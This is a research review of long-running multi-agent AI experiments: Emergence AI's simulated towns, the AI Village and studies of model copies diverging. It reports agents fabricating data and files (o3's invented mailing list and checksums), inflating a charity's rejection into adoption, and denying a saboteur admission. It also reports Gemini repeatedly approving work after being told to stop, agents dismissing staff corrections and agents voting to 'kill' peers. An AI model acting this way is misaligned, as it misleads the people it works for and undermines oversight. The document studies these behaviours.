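Akkil and colleagues argue that agents absorb the norms of those around them, which they call normative drift. Their evidence is the share of each model's actions that broke the rules:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10, by three agents |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219, by three agents |
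| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5, by two agents |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3, by two agents |

Only the Grok difference is large enough to need an explanation. The three Grok agents committed ten violations in their 2,277 actions in the mixed town. At the rate in their own town, they would have committed about 105. Fights come in bursts, so the actions are not independent, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

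The Gemini difference is small compared with the differences between Gemini agents in the same town. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. Assigning one of these characters to another model could have changed the average by more than the gap in the table. GPT-5-mini's five violations are too few to support a conclusion.

The three Claude violations in 8,168 actions were all part of one incident. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10 Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The town totals leave out intimidation, so the threat would not count as a crime there. Kade committed no violations in the Claude town, but it took fewer than half as many actions there as in the mixed town. At the mixed-town rate it would have committed 1.3 violations in the Claude town, and since the three violations came in one burst,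 having none there would not be surprising.

Nobody in the Claude town burned Kade's home, so Kade might have retaliated against an arsonist anywhere, without having learned anything from its neighbours. The company's announcement says Claude agents adopted coercive tactics, but Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, lived near the same arsonist and committed no violations. It published a statistical analysis of the town's violence and built a brick monument to dead agents. The audit also found no confirmed lies by either Claude agent in the mixed town, so there is no sign that their neighbours made them less honest.

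The theory is also too flexible to test easily, because it allows conduct to get better or worse in the same surroundings. Akkil and colleagues attribute the Grok agents' better conduct to a "low-violation majority" around them, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the Claude agents in the same town as facing a "high-violation majority".

Several other things could have lowered the Grok rate, including the change in roles. In the Grok town, Grok played all ten characters, including Anchor and Flora, who were heavily involved in the first day's fighting. In the mixed town, Gemini played those two, while Grok played Blackbox, Anvil and Genome. Blackbox committed nine of the ten Grok violations. Akkil and colleagues point out that Kade's role produced far more violations with Grok than with Claude, which is good evidence that the model matters. But that comparison doesn't show how Blackbox,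 Anvil and Genome had behaved in the Grok town.

Retaliation could account for much of the gap too. Suppose each violation provokes r further violations on average. One unprovoked punch then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

violations. If r is 0.9, as it might be among ten agents who all hit back, the total is ten. If the neighbours never hit back, it is one. Grok agents could therefore pick as many fights as before and end up with a tenth of the violations. This can't be the whole story, because Flora and Mira gave everyone in the mixed town plenty to retaliate against.

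The agents also differed in what they needed and how long they lived. The Grok town's rate comes from about four days in which all ten agents were running out of energy. In the mixed town, agents gave each other more credits than in any other surviving town, so they may have had less reason to steal, though this would not explain the fall in assaults. The three Grok agents there averaged 759 actions, while the two Claude agents averaged 4,084. These figures suggest that the Grok agents died early, and if so, nobody knows how they would have behaved later.

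An operator would want to know which explanation is right. If a Grok agent had absorbed a peaceful norm, it should stay peaceful for at least a while after moving back among other Grok agents, but if it had merely lacked opponents, it would start fighting again. Emergence AI could test this by moving agents between towns with their memories intact. A simpler first step would be to publish the violation rates of Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in the original Grok town.

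### One published run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its overall character stayed the same while the numbers varied. They publish one representative run of each town and don't say how much the numbers varied. The repeated runs make the collapse of the Grok town more convincing than a single run would, but readers can't judge a difference of one percentage point without knowing how much the runs varied. The researchers describe their observations as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models.

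The researchers chose cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. This choice may have favoured Claude, since they used Sonnet rather than Haiku, the cheapest model in the Claude family, while the Grok model ran without a reasoning step. The agents were also assigned ten different characters, so the simulation can't show whether identical agents would have developed different characters by themselves.

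The Substack author reamby objects in *The World that deleted itself* that the results describe models inside one company's idea of a society, with its own definitions of stability and collapse. The essay wrongly says the mixed town died out, but the objection is sound. Some models will look worse in a town that rewards agents for dominating others, and then counts punches, than in a town without that reward. It is safer to compare models within the same town design than to say how any of them would behave in an office.

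Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the results. Verdict reports that it builds agents for businesses and the systems that coordinate them. The company concludes in its announcement that formally verified safety, in which software proves mathematically that certain actions can't happen, must become a foundation of autonomous AI. Its press list, *Emergence coverage*, includes articles from September and October 2026 about its work on verified code and formal reasoning. This interest makes outside checks of the logs more important, though it doesn't make the logs wrong. The paper promises the logs, but in a 13 June copy of the project's repository, Akkil and colleagues still listed the full tool-call data as "coming soon".

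### The second version

Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) reports that Emergence AI started a second version on 29 June 2026 with eight towns and newer models. Seven towns ran on a single model each, among them Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and the eighth used a mix of models. This time the researchers staged attacks. On day 4 they sent phishing messages that offered free credits, and on day 10 they sent a false notice that human lawmakers were planning to shut the town down. On day 13 they gave agents a tool for reading one another's private diaries and told them it came from a break-in.

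This is only a partial replication, because the models changed and the attacks were new. The Grok town again died out on day 4, though with a different Grok model. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that the town's agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The GPT town lasted much longer than before, so its earlier extinction may have had more to do with GPT-5-mini than with the town's design.

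The second version also gives more direct evidence that agents influence one another's beliefs. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of them.

They also picked up one another's phrases. One agent began to warn that the "ledger remembers who", and others adopted the phrase, using it almost 5,000 times in 16 days, according to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*. The Gemini radio agent's catchphrase spread similarly, except that the agent was copying itself. The share of messages that human observers could not understand rose within the first few days, reaching about 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. It almost always stayed below 5% in the Qwen and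 Mistral towns.

Each town developed its own vocabulary. Claude agents used "name-first" to mean taking responsibility for a claim, while GPT agents used "clean null" to mean they had checked for a signal and found none. As with the radio stations, there is only one reported town per model, so these differences could be due to the model or to chance.

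## The AI Village, a group of agents running since 2025

The AI Village has kept a group of agents at work since 1 April 2025, whereas Emergence World's towns ran for about two weeks each. The Village's agents use real websites and email accounts and deal with real customers. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, runs the Village and sets the agents goals such as raising money for charity or organizing an event.

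### Forty actions at a time

The agents run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies. According to *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026), each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account with email, and an account on GitHub, a site for storing code. They talk in a group chat that usually has two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading company and the best open-source model, and one for the other agents.

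After about 40 actions, such as clicks, commands or messages, the harness prompts the agent to write down what to remember. The agent adds this entry to the end of its memory and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it, though not below a minimum length. The memory carries over from one goal to the next. To find something missing from its memory, an agent can ask another model to search the chat history from a given range of dates.

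Until summer 2025, anyone watching could write in the chat, and viewers helped the agents, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Since then, only AI Digest's staff have intervened. In a typical week, they post the goal and one to four other messages. Agents need the staff's approval before they contact people who haven't written to them first.

New agents join when companies release new models. Agents rarely leave, and when they do, it is usually because a company has shut down the model. The group and its working day have both grown several times over. The 2025 figures below come from *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026), and the August 2026 figures come from an outside observer's account, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026). The November figures come from AI Digest's agent pages, *Claude Opus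 5* and *Claude Opus 4.5*.

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Usual length of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | one to several weeks |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | one to several weeks |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | one to several weeks |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | one week, starting on Monday |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | months, with a separate goal for each agent |
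| November 2026 | 38 | 8 | about three weeks |

The Village's membership has changed, but individual agents run continuously. Three of the four original models had left by 24 April 2025, and the fourth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is not among the 38 agents of November 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April 2025 and has kept its memory through every goal since.

By late November 2026, Gemini had taken 358,414 actions over 2,038 active hours, or about 85 full days. That is less than half the running time of a radio station that broadcasts day and night for six months, but contexts in the Village are much shorter. If Gemini started a new session every 40 actions throughout, it has replaced its context about 9,000 times, compared with an estimated 130 or so for the six months of radio. Most of these replacements only add to the memory, so older facts are at risk mainly in the less frequent rewrites.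 Researchers could count the rewrites in the transcripts that AI Digest has released.

### o3's spreadsheets and Gemini's adversary

OpenAI's o3 joined in April 2025 and often left its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets. It also made up resources, including a phone and a budget. When the goal in August 2025 was to complete as many games as possible in a week, o3 spent the week scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet, according to AI Digest's timeline. The organisers eventually removed it because it kept spreading false information to the other agents.

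Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble began in a merchandise-selling competition that started on 26 June 2025. It kept misclicking, recorded the failures in its memory as bugs, and came to expect that the next failure would be a bug too. It spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026) recounts that the staff fixed Gemini's computer and talked with the model until it felt better.

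In December 2025 an organiser explained that most of the problems were the agents' own mistakes. Gemini accepted this and wrote in its memory that its whole catalogue of named bugs had been wrong. But the belief returned in other forms, and by June 2026 Gemini believed that a hostile adversary was operating through its system. On 22 June AI Digest asked all the other agents to help, as its *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes. They urged Gemini to run simple tests before changing its firewall. Gemini contacted a website and simulated a software installation, and when both worked it withdrew the theory.

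The organisers timed this recovery at nine minutes, and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. But Gemini was no better at its tasks, and it now blamed bugs for everything. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page says the retraction "didn't hold for long". In November, Gemini reported that a website's search was completely broken, then admitted that its own testing had been flawed.

The correction stopped Gemini from believing that its computer was broken, but Gemini kept misclicking, which had probably caused the belief. It therefore had new reasons in every session to believe this again. An observer who stopped watching a week after the intervention would have wrongly concluded that the recovery was lasting.

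The models that joined in late 2025 were steadier. When Tekofsky reviewed the year, GPT-5.2 had shown neither of o3's habits, and Gemini 3 Pro carried on through setbacks without expressing distress. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. Tekofsky also reports that a review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning found 64 cases where an agent planned to fabricate something and then did so, or about one in every 1,700 summaries.

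However, the newer agents had much less history. Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November, so by the end of the year it had about five weeks of memories, while Sonnet had nine months. Six months later, Opus 4.5 was writing thousands of numbered "fragments" of reflection a day, and the numbering passed 845,000. Better models probably explain most of the gain in skill, but Opus 4.5's five steady weeks poorly predicted its behavior in its seventh month.

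### The mailing list that never existed

A false belief in the Village can spread well beyond the agent that started it. In May and June 2025, four agents were organizing an event in San Francisco to celebrate Resonance, a story they had written. Readers can follow one such belief from agent to agent in AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* and the log *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), also from AI Digest.

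o3 announced that there was a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up, and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". An agent looking for the list could now find a file with the right name and nothing in it, which suggests that the names have been lost.

All four agents then searched for the names for four days. o3 reported checksums (codes computed from a file's contents) for files that did not exist. Viewers told the agents several times that there had never been a list, but they kept searching. Claude Opus 4 finally "rebuilt" the list from its mailbox, which produced a list that included the agents themselves and the help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues.

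On 13 June an organiser corrected the agents' related belief that the event's sign-up form had received responses and lost them. He told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated this and that they had all then recorded it in their memories.

The four matching memories all came from one agent, so their agreement was not independent evidence. Each search also left more messages and files about the list. One message had been enough to start the mistake, but a correction had to outweigh all of these records in every agent's memory. The search wasted more than eight hours, most of a working week for agents that ran two hours a day. The event still took place on 18 June, with 23 guests.

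Agents can also exaggerate a shared claim as they repeat it. In October 2025 the agents built a web page that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International declined, in separate replies to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. As Tekofsky recounts in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 soon wrote to others that Heifer had fully adopted it, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally.

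Opus 4.1 had read its own rejection correctly, and its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's contradictory claim, so the true fact had not been lost in a summary. Opus 4.1 used the more helpful of the two notes, which better storage would not have prevented.

In another incident, the agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated and took the staff's correction for gaslighting. Kozobarich found that one agent's history of the Village later described this as a formative moment, when the agents chose to trust their collective experience over official statements. Newcomers can read such a history, so an error could outlast the agents that made it. Kozobarich observes that agents write many such records but rarely return to them, which limits both the harm and the benefit of the records.

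### Less money and longer goals in 2026

In spring 2026 AI Digest repeated its first goal, raising money for charity, with newer models and a similar number of running hours. The agents raised $510, compared with $1,984 in 2025, although they produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to people. Viewers had given most of the money in 2025, when they could chat with the agents, and by 2026 an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also promoted the 2026 campaign mostly to other AIs. The amounts raised are therefore a poor measure of whether the agents had become more capable.

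The agents also played a game in which some of them had to secretly sabotage a shared project. Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said it. Another agent showed the message with its timestamp, but Kozobarich reports that by the end of the day the group no longer trusted its own records.

For several months from 6 July, each agent had its own goal. Opus 4.5 tried to gain subscribers for its newsletter, which stayed near 1,900 for most of that time and ended with about 2,100. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote serial fiction and had passed 3,000 chapters by mid-October.

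On 11 November the agents began a shared census of the world's AI agents. Claude Fable 5.2 was leading it by late November, and only agents on a short list could approve changes. Gemini repeatedly approved work that nobody had assigned to it. Each time GPT-6 Astra told it to stop, it apologized and promised to hold back, then did it again. The latest goal, for 1 to 11 December, is "Maximize your own joy". Under this goal, Opus 4.5 had published 219 short, numbered essays by 4 December.

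Some agents now hardly respond to the Village's stated goals, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, an article by the Village's team. Its main examples are Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 tries to recruit other agents to its own schemes. Time in the Village alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 have been there longer than DeepSeek-V3.2 and the team doesn't single them out.

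### "Rules in memory don't run themselves"

On 25 May 2026, the agents' goal for the day was to improve their own memories. They could not change the harness, but they could change what they wrote and where they kept it. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that many of them arrived at nearly the same design, a short memory that points to a larger archive on GitHub. Opus 4.5 cut its memory from about 7,000 words to 500.

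Claude Opus 4.7 had a rule in its memory to check recent events for its own messages before sending feedback, but it still sent duplicates twice. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" and that it had to turn them into steps at fixed points in its work.

GPT-5.5 then wrote a script to run before each chat message. The script requires a note with four fields and blocks duplicates. Opus 4.7 moved its seven most important rules into a file to read every session, and the stories behind them into a second file to open when needed. The harness does not supply this file automatically, so the agent needs a reminder in its memory to open it.

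The agents spent most of the day building memory systems, but nobody measured whether they made fewer mistakes afterwards. The archives also depended on an outside company, GitHub. Four weeks later, GitHub had banned some of the agents' accounts, which could have cut those agents off from anything stored only there.

The approach did reappear in an agent that joined after the exercise. In November, Claude Opus 5's memory included a note to begin each session by checking the time, the state of the shared project and the last ten or so events in the chat. The agent had twice saved a plan for its next step in memory and missed an instruction that arrived in the meantime. A memory can thus be out of date by the time the agent first reads it, even if it was accurate when the agent wrote it.

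### Two agents on one model

Many agents have kept recognizable habits for months. Tekofsky describes patterns across whole model families in 2025: OpenAI's agents left their goals to work on spreadsheets or infrastructure, Gemini agents assumed that working systems were broken, and Claude agents exaggerated their achievements. But with only one agent per model, as at the radio stations, we can't tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that agent's history.

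There is some evidence that o3's inventions did not depend on months of accumulated notes. When AI Digest gave it an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, it made up a name and password. When asked to build a personal website in another fresh start, it invented a person called Alex Doe. Memory may still have made the inventions worse. Tekofsky suspects that later summaries left out the fact that the data was fake.

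The Gemini agents' distrust appears in several separate memories. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro also saw its environment as hostile. When nobody could reproduce the bugs it had reported, it recorded that it had disproved them itself, without mentioning the organiser who had corrected it. Gemini 3.1 Pro once listed some discussion threads to avoid because the agents in them were only talking to themselves. When it compressed its memory, this became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

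Three Gemini agents with separate memories showed similar distrust, which suggests a trait of the model family, but the agents were not isolated from one another. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who describe their account as far from rigorous, also saw Claude agents come to share the Gemini agents' belief in bugs, so later Gemini agents could have picked up some of their distrust from other agents too.

Two agents ran on Opus 4.5 at the same time, which allows a closer comparison. The second joined on 26 January 2026 with a harness based on Claude Code. Binksmith writes that the organisers noticed no major difference in competence over four months. The agents' working habits differed, however. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* page describes how the second agent worked from the command line and handled code changes for others. In a competition to find breaking news, it automated the job and collected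 more than 400,000 "stories", including government notices from as far back as 2012.

Both agents produced huge numbers of similar items, which may be a tendency of the model. But the first agent wrote its fragments months after the second had announced its totals in the chat, so it may have copied the idea. Gemini 2.5 Pro later wrote more than 4,400 poems, so the habit isn't unique to Opus 4.5.

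In one of AI Digest's charts of chat messages per hour, the two Opus 4.5 agents sent 8.2 and 6.1 messages an hour, while the whole group ranged from 1.0 to 16.8. In another chart, from November, the first Opus 4.5 agent sent only 1.7. The difference between that agent's two rates is larger than the difference between the two agents in the first chart. The two agents also had different harnesses and starting dates, so the differences between them can't be attributed to memory alone.

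### Changing conditions and watchful organisers

The number of agents, the working hours, the goals and the rules on contacting people all changed during the Village's first 20 months, sometimes within weeks of each other. A trend in how the agents behave could come from any of these changes. For example, Opus 4.5 was six months old when it began to write its fragments in bulk, but by then it was also working alongside far more agents, some of which were counting things too.

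The organisers also affect what they observe. They stepped in when Gemini 2.5 Pro was at its worst in 2025 and again in 2026, so nobody knows whether it would have recovered by itself. They removed o3, which ended the clearest case of an agent misleading its group. Some agents suspect they are in a test. On 31 December 2025, for example, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that this was the date "in this simulation".

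Most published accounts come from AI Digest. Claude models write the summaries on its timeline and agent pages, which warn that the summaries may contain mistakes. Binksmith acknowledges that the organisers miss much of what happens. AI Digest now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who analyse the transcripts, according to its *Interactive AI explainers* page.

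## Whether copies of one model grow apart over time

In a simulation, researchers can start several copies of a model from the same state, which allows a cleaner comparison than the two Opus 4.5 agents in the AI Village. However, they rarely run the copies for more than a few days.

### Drift and divergence

Agents that began alike diverge when differences grow between them. An agent drifts when it changes from how it started, and this can happen without divergence.

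Suppose an operator starts ten copies of a customer support agent with the same instructions. After three months, all ten write much shorter replies than they did in the first week. Every copy has drifted, but a customer still couldn't tell them apart. If five copies had started writing shorter replies and five longer ones, the average length might not have changed, and an operator who tracked only the average would have missed the divergence. The operator has to compare each copy with its own first week to find drift, and with the other copies to find divergence.

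Differences between copies can level off, keep growing or jump when one copy falls into a new pattern. A single formula covers levelling off and steady growth. Let x(t) be a copy's deviation on day t from the course that all the copies share, for instance in the length of its replies. Each day the copy keeps a share φ of its deviation and adds some random change with variance σ²:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

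If every copy starts with a deviation of zero, the variance between copies after t days is

σ²(1 − φ^(2t)) ÷ (1 − φ²) when φ is below 1, and tσ² when φ = 1

A copy loses 2% of its deviation each day if φ = 0.98, perhaps because it rereads its instructions at every turn, and loses none if φ = 1.

| Time | Variance if φ = 0.98 | Variance if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.96σ² | 2σ² |
| 100 days | about 25σ² | 100σ² |

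After two days, the variance is practically the same in both cases. After a hundred days, the variance with φ = 0.98 has almost stopped growing and is a quarter of the variance in the other case. This illustration isn't fitted to real agents, and the value 0.98 is arbitrary.

The formula doesn't account for sudden changes in behavior. A radio agent that starts copying its own catchphrase could sound like its sister stations for weeks, then stop sounding like any of them within days. Small daily changes before then would not help predict the shift.

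In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar formula to conversations of up to about ten turns. At each turn they measured how far a model's next-word probabilities were from GPT-4.1's. The distance settled at a stable level, as it would with φ below 1. Restating the user's goal lowered the estimated level for one small Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6.

These results concern drift, since the comparison was with a different model, not another copy. Random noise in the measurements could also make the pull look stronger than it is, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. A radio agent that speaks every five minutes takes ten turns in less than an hour.

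### The first different word

Copies begin to write different text almost immediately. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), three models attempted 500 programming tasks ten times in each of several set-ups, for a total of 60,000 runs. Half of the set-ups used a temperature of 0, at which a model should always choose the most probable next token. Even then, two runs of the same task typically differed within the first 1% of their text.

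In one case, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Rounding is one reason temperature 0 doesn't make copies identical. Computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the machine is processing together. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that for some inputs these small rounding errors change a model's output unpredictably, while for others they have no effect.

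Copies that produce different text can still be about equally good overall. In one set-up, the model Devstral-2 solved between 61.8% and 65.0% of the tasks in each of its ten rounds. In any five attempts, it solved about 76% of tasks at least once but only 49% every time, so the copies got different results on about a quarter of the tasks.

Each attempt also started with an empty context, so a copy that went wrong on one task started the next in the same state as the others. Differences between copies can build up only if something carries over from one task to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues excluded harnesses that summarize the context and left their effect to future work.

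### Fifty agents in ten identical worlds

In the fifty-agent study by Alisch and colleagues, differences could build up over time because the agents wrote their own memories. Agents within a world had different personas, but each persona started once in each of ten worlds, with the same model and an empty memory. The worlds differed only in random word choice and the resulting timing of turns.

The agents had no assigned goal. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and the harness woke them after 30 minutes without activity. In all ten worlds, almost every agent was in contact with others during the first hours, and the network then shrank to a few lasting pairs.

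Alisch and colleagues count a pair as lasting once it has been in contact for seven hours in a row. A pair that had recently started talking had a 57% chance of falling silent in the next hour and a 4% chance of becoming a lasting pair. Silent pairs rarely resumed contact. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in a world became lasting. Even these were short-lived by the standards of a persistent deployment. A lasting pair stayed in contact from one hour to the next 81% of the time, and at that rate it would have its first silent hour after about five more hours.

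Of 37 measures that describe a whole world, 32 were stable across the ten repeats, including how tightly the network clusters, how often pairs fall silent and how well an agent's expressed emotions predict its later behaviour. A measure counted as stable if its standard deviation across worlds was less than 0.71 times its average. That threshold is fairly lenient, but most measures passed easily, with a median ratio of 0.17 among the 31 that the study plots.

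The five measures that failed mostly describe whether similar agents seek each other out, and their averages were close to zero. Because the test divides by the average, such measures will nearly always fail it, even if they hardly vary. The failures suggest that the agents had no consistent preference for similar partners, not that some worlds were very different from others.

The averages were stable, but who talked to whom differed greatly between worlds. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, 370 lasted in only one. A copy of an agent therefore usually ended up with different companions in another world, although the network around it had much the same shape.

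Some pairs did re-form more often than chance would predict. Twenty-three pairs lasted in four or more worlds, compared with an expected 12.2 if each agent had kept its number of lasting partners in every world but the partners had been assigned at random. Pairs that lasted in two or more worlds, or in three or more, showed no such excess. A few pairs seem to have formed repeatedly because of the agents' personas, while most other pairings seem to have depended on circumstance.

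Similar personalities hardly predicted which pairs would last. The emotions agents expressed when they first met were a better predictor. Pairs whose emotions were similar and unusually strong became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate. Such emotions pass within hours, so a copy's mood at one meeting may influence whom it talks to for the rest of the run, and therefore what goes into its memory. But the emotions didn't improve predictions once Alisch and colleagues accounted for how much the two agents had talked in the first hours after meeting, so the amount of talk may matter more than the mood.

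### Results that failed with other models

All of these figures come from the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The same personas formed quite different networks with other models:

| Model | Worlds | Lasting partners per agent | Pairs lasting in four or more worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 | 3.2 | 23 (12.2 expected) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 | 0 (1.9 expected) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 | — |
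| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 | — |

With Gemini, the average agent stayed in lasting contact with 39 of its 49 possible partners, so the agents did not narrow their contact to a few select pairs. Agents run on Llama 4 Scout did form select pairs, but the same pairs did not keep recurring. Three other collections of personas, run on Qwen, also showed no excess of recurring pairs. But each collection had only five worlds, and five of the original ten worlds would usually have been too few to reveal the effect.

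The link between first meetings and lasting pairs did not hold with Llama 4 Scout either. In the first Scout world, pairs with strong, similar emotions became lasting pairs at 1.39 times the usual rate, which looked like a replication, but the average over ten Scout worlds was 1.04, too close to 1 to count as an effect.

### Swapping memories and personas

Alisch and colleagues also tested how much of an agent's behaviour depends on its memory. In a separate world, they added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then used saved states to build agents that combined one agent's persona with another's memory. They gave these agents 40 tasks that yield 105 measures of personality and behaviour.

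On a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result, ordinary agents averaged 0.19 and the authoritarian agent 0.90. Twenty ordinary agents that kept their personas but received the authoritarian agent's memory averaged 0.60. The authoritarian persona with ordinary agents' memories averaged 0.57.

In Alisch and colleagues' summary, both kinds of swap moved agents about 60% of the way towards the donor. Measured from the ordinary agents' average, the borrowed memory covered 59% of the gap and the borrowed persona 53%. The two percentages don't add up to 100 because the scale measures distance from the ordinary agents across many traits, and a memory also reflects the persona that wrote it.

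The swaps also changed what agents did in a running world. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by the end of its run. An ordinary agent restarted with the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history took no actions in the next 24 hours, compared with 49 when restarted with its own.

Another swap exchanged the histories of two sociable agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. Jacquelynn's account, now carrying Leonard's history, addressed 1,148 messages to other agents in a day, compared with 53 without the swap. Leonard's regular partner Mary addressed 574 messages to his account in the unswapped restart. After the swap, she addressed none to it and 30 to the account that carried his history.

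Two copies with the same model and instructions could therefore behave very differently if their memories were different enough. This result doesn't show how different their memories would become. The authoritarian agent's memories came from an extreme persona, whereas two copies with the same persona would probably write more similar notes. All twenty recipients also had the same donor, in one world and on one model. A closer test would swap one persona's memories between two of the ten worlds, because only chance and experience would have made those memories different.

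### Ten identical agents on a grid

An earlier study by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, tested whether identical agents can become individuals through conversation. It placed ten agents on a 50-by-50 grid. All ran on a small Llama 2 model without personas or memories and differed only in their names and positions. At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to any others within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation and chose where to move.

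The researchers gave the agents a 93-question Myers-Briggs questionnaire at the start and the end. It sorts people into 16 types, each with a four-letter code. Nine agents began as INFJ and one as INTJ. After 100 steps, they were spread over five other types.

Most of the agents drifted in the same direction on one personality scale, but the group diverged on another. Eight of the nine INFJ agents moved from "feeling" to "thinking". All ten agents started as introverts, and five ended as extraverts.

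The change in types probably exaggerates the change in behaviour. On three of the four scales the agents started near the midpoint, where a few different answers can change a letter of the type. In further trials, agents that could not exchange messages ended up with fewer types, which suggests that conversation contributed to the variety. But conversation also made the agents more alike in some ways. Agents near one another wrote similar messages, and invented features such as a cave and a hidden treasure spread among neighbours, though the agents' private summaries remained distinct.

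Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, examined how such differences could become permanent. The main test was a numerical simulation without a language model. Five agents started with the same tendencies to be calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic, and each then went through its own random series of experiences. The agents settled into different dispositions when reflection strengthened the tendencies that suited those experiences, but not when the software only recorded the reflections.

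The comparison group's result was guaranteed because its underlying tendencies were fixed. The simulation shows that this kind of feedback can make identical agents diverge. It does not show that reflections stored as text are harmless, because in an agent built on a language model the text itself can change behaviour, as the memory swaps showed.

One of Liu's agents, for example, jumped to a new dominant disposition twice and settled on the last one only at step 508 of 600, so a check at step 500 would have misidentified its final disposition. Liu also had the model DeepSeek-Chat speak for the agents in interviews. Their answers differed more than those of the comparison group, but this is weak evidence that the model itself diverged, because it was given a different profile for each agent.

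### What holds copies together

Copies of one model have identical weights and so the same tendencies, which may limit how far they grow apart. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and ran this three times for each of five models. The copies kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped drifting further from where it began.

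Separate runs also stayed fairly close in meaning, which fits the levelling-off case. A curve fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted, with an average error of 0.06, where each model would level off. The typical distance from the start was about 0.19, so the early rounds gave a useful but rough forecast.

These copies had nothing to talk about except what they had already said. A deployed copy deals with different customers and problems from the other copies, which could push it further from them. Even in the closed conversations, runs of the model Phi-4 at temperature 0 were on average 0.45 apart, three times as far as they had moved from their own openings.

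Kong and colleagues also trained a small model to produce more varied output. Its runs moved further apart, but only because each got stuck repeating different nonsense. A growing distance between copies can therefore mean that they have broken down in different ways rather than developed distinct characters.

Shared instructions should also keep copies similar, since the harness supplies them again at every turn. This would lower φ in the formula. Training can have a similar effect by giving all copies the same bad habits. If every copy of a model tends to exaggerate its achievements, ten copies may all exaggerate more over time, and so drift without diverging from one another.

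Separate memories push copies apart, because a copy that writes an odd new habit into its notes will read it again later, while the other copies won't. The harness also matters. In MicroVerse, one setting affected how often agents revised their own identity files, so two copies of a model might stop growing apart in one harness but continue in another.

Contact between agents does not reliably make them more alike. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The average content of posts settled quickly, but individual agents remained diverse and hardly adapted to the agents they interacted with. However, Moltbook's agents have different operators, so they may have stayed diverse because of differences in models and instructions that copies would not have.

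On this evidence, copies with the same job and instructions seem more likely to keep growing apart in what they know and whom they deal with than in tone and general ability. New customers and projects can add to a copy's memory without limit, while its tone depends heavily on weights and instructions that stay the same. Nobody has tested this prediction over a long run.

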